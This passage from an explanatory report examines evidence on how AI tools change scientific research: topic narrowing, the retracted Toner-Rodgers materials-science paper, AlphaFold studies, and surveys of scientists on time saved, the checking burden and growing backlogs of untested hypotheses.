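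To measure the range of topics, the researchers turned each paper's title and abstract into a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. In samples of papers, the distance from the centre to the furthest paper was typically 4.63% shorter for AI papers than for others. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, so the work clustered around popular results with little exchange between the papers in each cluster. Topics with plentiful data attracted the most AI use, while a topic's popularity or funding priority made almost no difference. Some scientists also report that AI has moved them towards safer projects.

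The narrowing is modest, and part of it may come from the measure, because AI papers share terms such as "neural network" that could place them closer together even when their subjects differ. The comparison is also between AI papers and other papers, so it doesn't show that science as a whole is covering less ground. That would happen only if scientists dropped other topics to write AI papers, not if they wrote them in addition to their other work.

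Sun and colleagues argue that a tool's effect on the range of research depends on where it improves the odds most, which could reconcile this narrowing with the spread of research after AlphaFold. Suppose a familiar project has a 60% chance of success and is worth 10 if it succeeds, while an unfamiliar one has a 5% chance and is worth 40. Their expected values are 6 and 2, so a scientist picks the familiar project. A tool that raises the chances to 66% and 20% makes the values 6.6 and 8, and the scientist switches, much as long shots move up the list in Weitzman's theory. A tool that raises only the familiar project's chance, to 80%, makes that project even more attractive. AlphaFold may widen research because it predicts many proteins well even when nobody has solved the structure of a close relative, whereas most AI tools work best where data are already plentiful.

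### The Toner-Rodgers paper

For several months, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) seemed to provide the evidence that all these studies lack. It described the randomised introduction of an AI tool to materials scientists at a large US company. Randomisation would have removed the doubt about whether scientists who choose to use AI differ from those who don't. The paper claimed large gains in new materials, patents and products, with most of the benefit going to the best scientists.

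The author was a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Nature* and The Decoder covered the paper. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* collects documents on the case, including a March 2025 report by the Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers.

In May 2025, MIT disowned the paper, stating in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. MIT asked for the paper to be withdrawn from its preprint site, and the author left the university. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two prominent MIT economists thanked in the paper, had reported their concerns to the university, and they said nobody should rely on the paper's findings. MIT kept its review confidential, citing student privacy law, so outsiders don't know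 exactly what was wrong with the data.

AI may still help materials scientists, but this paper is no longer evidence that it does. Other studies provide evidence for only part of what it claimed.

| Claim that lost its support | What other evidence there is |
|---|---|
| Scientists given AI discover more materials | A-Lab has made predicted compounds, but without a comparison group of scientists |
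| The extra discoveries lead to more patents and products | Hill and Stein found no rise in early drug tests, and the Innovation Growth Lab found mixed effects on applied work |
| The discoveries are more novel | Studies of AlphaFold disagree |
| The best scientists gain the most | Tranchero found that companies with more knowledge chose better leads, but studied firms and genetic data |
| A randomised trial shows that AI caused the gains | METR ran randomised trials, but with software developers |

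A paper based on one unnamed company's records is hard for outsiders to check. The AlphaFold studies use a public archive, so when Mohnen and Gans disagree with Sun and colleagues, other researchers can rerun both analyses.

### Measuring the time to a verdict

Counts of papers and patents can miss the effect that matters most here, which is learning sooner whether an idea works. If a laboratory starts ten projects and only one leads to a paper, a tool that shows each of the nine failures after three months instead of twelve saves 81 months of work. The laboratory still publishes one paper until it uses the saved time to start new projects. The counts can also rise when ideas aren't tested any faster, for example if AI only speeds up the writing.

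Failed ideas are mostly missing from the data. Mohnen and Gans describe the Protein Structure Initiative, which ran from 2000 to 2017 and tried to solve protein structures efficiently and in large numbers. Fewer than 3% of the proteins it selected ended up as structures in the archive. A study of the archive alone would miss the rest, along with the time laboratories spent on them.

None of these studies directly measures the time from an idea to evidence on whether it works. The delay of 1.7 or 2.8 years in Hoelzemann and colleagues' work comes closest, but it measures how long a whole field took to find a strong genetic lead, and it concerns early data, not AI. Google DeepMind, which made AlphaFold, reports that the plant scientist Cyril Zipfel saw research timelines shrink drastically with the tool, but this is one laboratory's experience.

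The Protein Data Bank could support a better measurement. It records when scientists collected their data and when they deposited the structure, and the median gap is 11 months. Hill and Stein report this figure but don't compare the gap before and after AlphaFold. If AlphaFold speeds up the analysis, the gap should have shrunk most for proteins with no relative whose structure was already solved. A fair comparison would need to account for how hard each structure was to solve, because Sun and colleagues found that laboratories tend to use AlphaFold on harder cases with poorer data. The gap also leaves out the months scientists spend growing crystals before they collect data.

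## What scientists report

Archives such as the Protein Data Bank leave out ideas that scientists dropped or never found time to test, so the simplest way to learn about those ideas is to ask scientists. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 working scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom about how AI had changed their research.

The team also studied about 15 million anonymous interactions with Google's Gemini. Software removed chats that were unrelated to work or about coursework, kept those that fitted research-heavy occupations, then selected the scientific ones. That left about 360,000, according to the Chinese news site Sina (2026). About 42% of these concerned quantitative data analysis and modelling, and the next largest share concerned writing up results.

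The third source was a list of 2,690 specialised models, such as AlphaFold. Scientists tend to use chatbots and specialised models together. For example, a biologist might use a chatbot to search papers and write code, and AlphaFold to predict a protein's shape. The chat logs and the model list show what scientists use AI for, but only the survey covered whether it saves time and where work now gets stuck.

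### Nearly seven hours a week

About 47% of the scientists said they used some form of AI every day, and another 31% every week. About three-quarters said AI saved them time. Those who reported a net saving put it at an average of 6.9 hours a week, according to THE Journal's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). If everyone else saved nothing, the average for the whole group is about five hours.

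Scientists put most of the saved time back into research. Nearly 30% of it went into producing more, about 20% into running experiments and collecting data, and about 20% into harder problems. Someone who saves 6.9 hours a week would therefore gain about 1.4 hours for experiments and data collection, or about 17% more than the nearly eight hours a week that researchers in many fields already spend on them. The extra time would produce evidence sooner if the scientist's own time is what limits testing, but it wouldn't help a team waiting for mice to age or for a slot on a shared instrument.

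The saving of 6.9 hours a week is the scientists' own estimate, and the software developers in METR's first trial overestimated their savings by 39 percentage points. An error that large would exceed the scientists' whole saving, which is 17% of a 40-hour week. Today's tools are much better than those in that trial, and the true saving may well be substantial, but the survey can't establish its size.

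More than 80% of the scientists also said that their own or their laboratory's output had risen over the past three years, and nearly 90% expected further growth over the next three. Output would have risen at many laboratories without AI, and the survey has no comparison group to show how many.

### More ideas waiting for a test

| Answer | Share of scientists |
|---|---|
| Main bottleneck has moved to later stages of research in the past two years | 44% |
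| Backlog of untested hypotheses has grown | 41% |
| Backlog of untested hypotheses has shrunk | About 25% |
| Physical experiments and data collection are the main constraint now | 24% |
| The same, in physical sciences and engineering | 30% |

About a quarter of the scientists named physical experiments and data collection as the constraint, more than named any other. The respondents include computer scientists and social scientists, many of whom have no laboratory.

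Codreanu and colleagues attribute the backlogs to AI speeding up the early stages of research while tests stay slow. The survey answers fit that explanation but don't prove it, because a backlog also grows when a laboratory can run fewer tests. American scientists took the survey in a year when some funders were awarding far fewer new grants.

How researchers use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, gives another reason for doubt. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) combines data from 207,049 research sessions with a survey of 528 researchers. According to a summary on the Korean forum PyTorchKR (2026), the researchers rated generating ideas and collecting data as the most important parts of their work but did little of either with Claude. If scientists seldom ask chatbots for ideas, the extra hypotheses may come from elsewhere, such as faster data analysis, which turns up more patterns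 to follow up, or specialised models, which can list thousands of candidate molecules.

A longer backlog matters only if it contains ideas worth testing. In an interview with Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu said the team had not examined the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering. If he is right, scientists are missing discoveries because they haven't tested these ideas. If most of the ideas are weak, laboratories lose little by leaving them untested, as long as they can tell which ones are weak.

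Codreanu hopes that AI can help by scoring each hypothesis for feasibility, novelty and expected value. He thinks the hard part is weighing an easy test of a minor idea against an expensive test of an uncertain but valuable one. Weitzman's rule gives an answer when the odds and payoffs are known, but scientists can usually only guess at them.

### The cost of checking

Codreanu calls the time scientists spend checking AI output a "verification tax". Among those who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time on checking and 46% spend more than a quarter, he told Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. The average is therefore at least 16% of the saved time, or about an hour a week. Some respondents may not have subtracted this time when they estimated their savings, so the actual saving could be less than 6.9 hours a week.

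AI saves time on a task only if using it and checking the result together take less time than doing the task by hand. Suppose a statistical program takes a scientist five hours to write, and an AI writes it in ten minutes. If checking it takes an hour, the scientist saves almost four hours. If the program is so tangled that checking it takes six hours, writing it by hand would have been faster.

In mathematics, Lean can do much of the checking. The experts who graded Aletheia's answers found that proofs in ordinary language take far longer to check, but a mathematician can still check them at a desk.

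Biologists often can't check an AI's output without an experiment. If an AI predicts what a protein does, somebody has to make the protein and test it in a living system. Scientists in health and the life sciences reported spending the largest share of their saved time on checking. Some of that checking may have been necessary without AI, since a biologist who guessed the protein's function from the literature would have needed the same experiment. Only the time spent on mistakes that the biologist wouldn't have made is extra, and the survey answers don't separate it from the rest.

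Cheaper laboratory tests would reduce both. In July 2026 the US National Science Foundation gave Northwestern University $20 million for an automated laboratory. Researchers can remotely describe the protein they want, then AI designs it and machines make and test it. The laboratory aims to make and characterise more than 300,000 proteins in four years, or over 200 a day. Codreanu expects people to keep checking AI's work in the short and medium term, however good the models get, because clinical testing, replication and expert judgment are central to science.

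Reviewers check papers too, and scientists in the survey worried about low-quality papers and the load on peer review. If a scientist saves an hour by checking less carefully, a reviewer may have to spend that hour instead.

### Broader fields, safer projects

More than 60% of the scientists said AI had broadened research agendas and raised ambitions in their field. But nearly half said it pushed them towards safer, more incremental projects in their own work, and fewer than 30% said it made them more willing to take on risky ones.

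Codreanu thinks both effects are real. AI makes it easier to find a method in another discipline and see how it might apply, which widens a field's sense of what is possible. But when scientists choose their next project, they are drawn to problems with plentiful data and clear standards of success, where AI helps most. Respondents' answers about their own projects probably deserve more weight, because they know what they chose but have only an impression of what their field is doing.

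When Bao and colleagues asked scientists to rate AI-generated hypotheses, the preference for ideas likely to be true was strongest in biology and medicine and weakest in the social sciences. They suspect that life scientists avoid risky ideas because failed experiments in their fields are so expensive. Cheaper tests might change that, but generating ideas faster would do little.

A move to safer projects could also make AI look more useful than it is. Suppose a scientist drops a project that needs three years of new measurements for one that takes six months with existing data. The scientist now gets results sooner and probably succeeds more often, but neither idea has become quicker to test.

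### Who answered the survey

Codreanu and colleagues recruited the scientists through online panels, whose members have signed up to answer questionnaires. Hall notes that frequent users of AI may therefore be overrepresented. This would inflate the figure for daily use most and affect the backlog figures less. For example, backlogs might have grown for 50% of daily users and 33% of everyone else, which would produce the survey's 41%. If only a quarter of all scientists use AI daily, the true figure would then be 37%.

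More backlogs grew than shrank, and the 16-point gap is too large to be due to chance. In a random sample of 637 people, its margin of error would be about six points.

The study also comes mainly from a company that sells AI tools. Of its 18 authors, 15 are affiliated with Google or Google DeepMind and the other three with MIT FutureTech, a research group at MIT. That is a reason for caution about the hours saved, since time savings help sell the tools. The findings on checking, backlogs and safer projects are more credible because they don't make the tools look better.

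A survey with a known list of people to invite can at least check who didn't reply. Bao and colleagues invited researchers who had written particular preprints. They found no measurable difference between those who replied and those who didn't, and discarded 22% of the responses as careless or unreliable. CSTEPS's *How Are Academic Scientists Using AI in Teaching and Research?* used a nationally representative sample of US university faculty, but its 232 people were too few to support many conclusions about separate fields.

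### Other surveys of scientists

Estimates of how many scientists use AI vary widely. Aiken and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 survey of researchers worldwide in which 58% used AI tools, up from 37% in 2024. The publisher Wiley surveyed nearly 5,000 researchers in more than 70 countries, and The Decoder's *Scientists see potential in AI, but hesitate to embrace it, survey finds* gives results for the first 1,043.

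| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Share who use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codreanu and colleagues | 637 scientists in the US and UK, from online panels | Any form of AI, at least sometimes | 93% |
| Survey cited by Aiken and colleagues | Researchers worldwide, in 2025 | AI tools in their work | 58% |
| Wiley, reported by The Decoder | First 1,043 of nearly 5,000 researchers | AI tools in their research | 45% |

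Part of the spread is real growth, since use rose by 21 points in one year in the survey that Aiken and colleagues cite. Wording also matters, because "some form of AI" includes image classifiers and AlphaFold, which scientists may not think of as AI tools.

Scientists' attitudes to AI differ widely. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists on a special ChatGPT plan. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But almost half of the scientists who answered a *Nature* poll felt broadly negative about AI tools, and many felt pressure to use them anyway, for fear of being left behind (*Scientists have a bad case of AI FOMO, Nature poll reveals*, 2026).

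Differences between the samples probably explain much of this gap. Scientists who sign up for a ChatGPT plan are likely to be keen on it, and all three researchers behind that study work for OpenAI. The *Nature* poll may have attracted people with a grievance. The two results also measure different things, since a scientist can dislike a tool and still expect it to speed up work. In the survey that Aiken and colleagues cite, only 22% of US respondents thought AI would improve the quality of their work.

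The studies' findings are most consistent on which tasks scientists give to AI. Data analysis made up 27.6% of researchers' working time, but 33.7% of research sessions with Claude and 48.1% of those with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages to ChatGPT. Researchers hardly used Claude for the tasks where AI is least capable, which include most physical work.

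They also agree that people still have to check the AI's work. The ChatGPT users asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests, and more often when the work needed more expertise. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) describes a group of climate scientists who wrote an assessment of the research with AI. All of them thought the AI had made the work at least twice as fast, and 31% thought it had made it more than ten times as fast. None fully trusted the AI, and 31% did not trust it at all.

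A large gain on one task can mean only a modest gain over a week. A scientist who spends ten hours a week on tasks that AI makes three times faster saves 6.7 hours, close to the average in the Google survey. In a 40-hour week, that raises output by about a fifth if the saved time is as productive as the rest. Anthropic's economic model gives much larger gains for statistics and computer science, where little of the work is physical. In its scenarios, research output in those two fields roughly doubles with current AI and rises by up to 15 or 16 times if AI takes over every non-physical step. The researchers present these figures as results of their assumptions, not as forecasts.

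A separate Anthropic study may provide better evidence on research time. It began with a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in early 2026 and includes an ongoing randomised experiment that gives researchers access to Claude Code. Most of these scientists work with data rather than laboratory samples, so the results will be more informative about analysis than about physical experiments.
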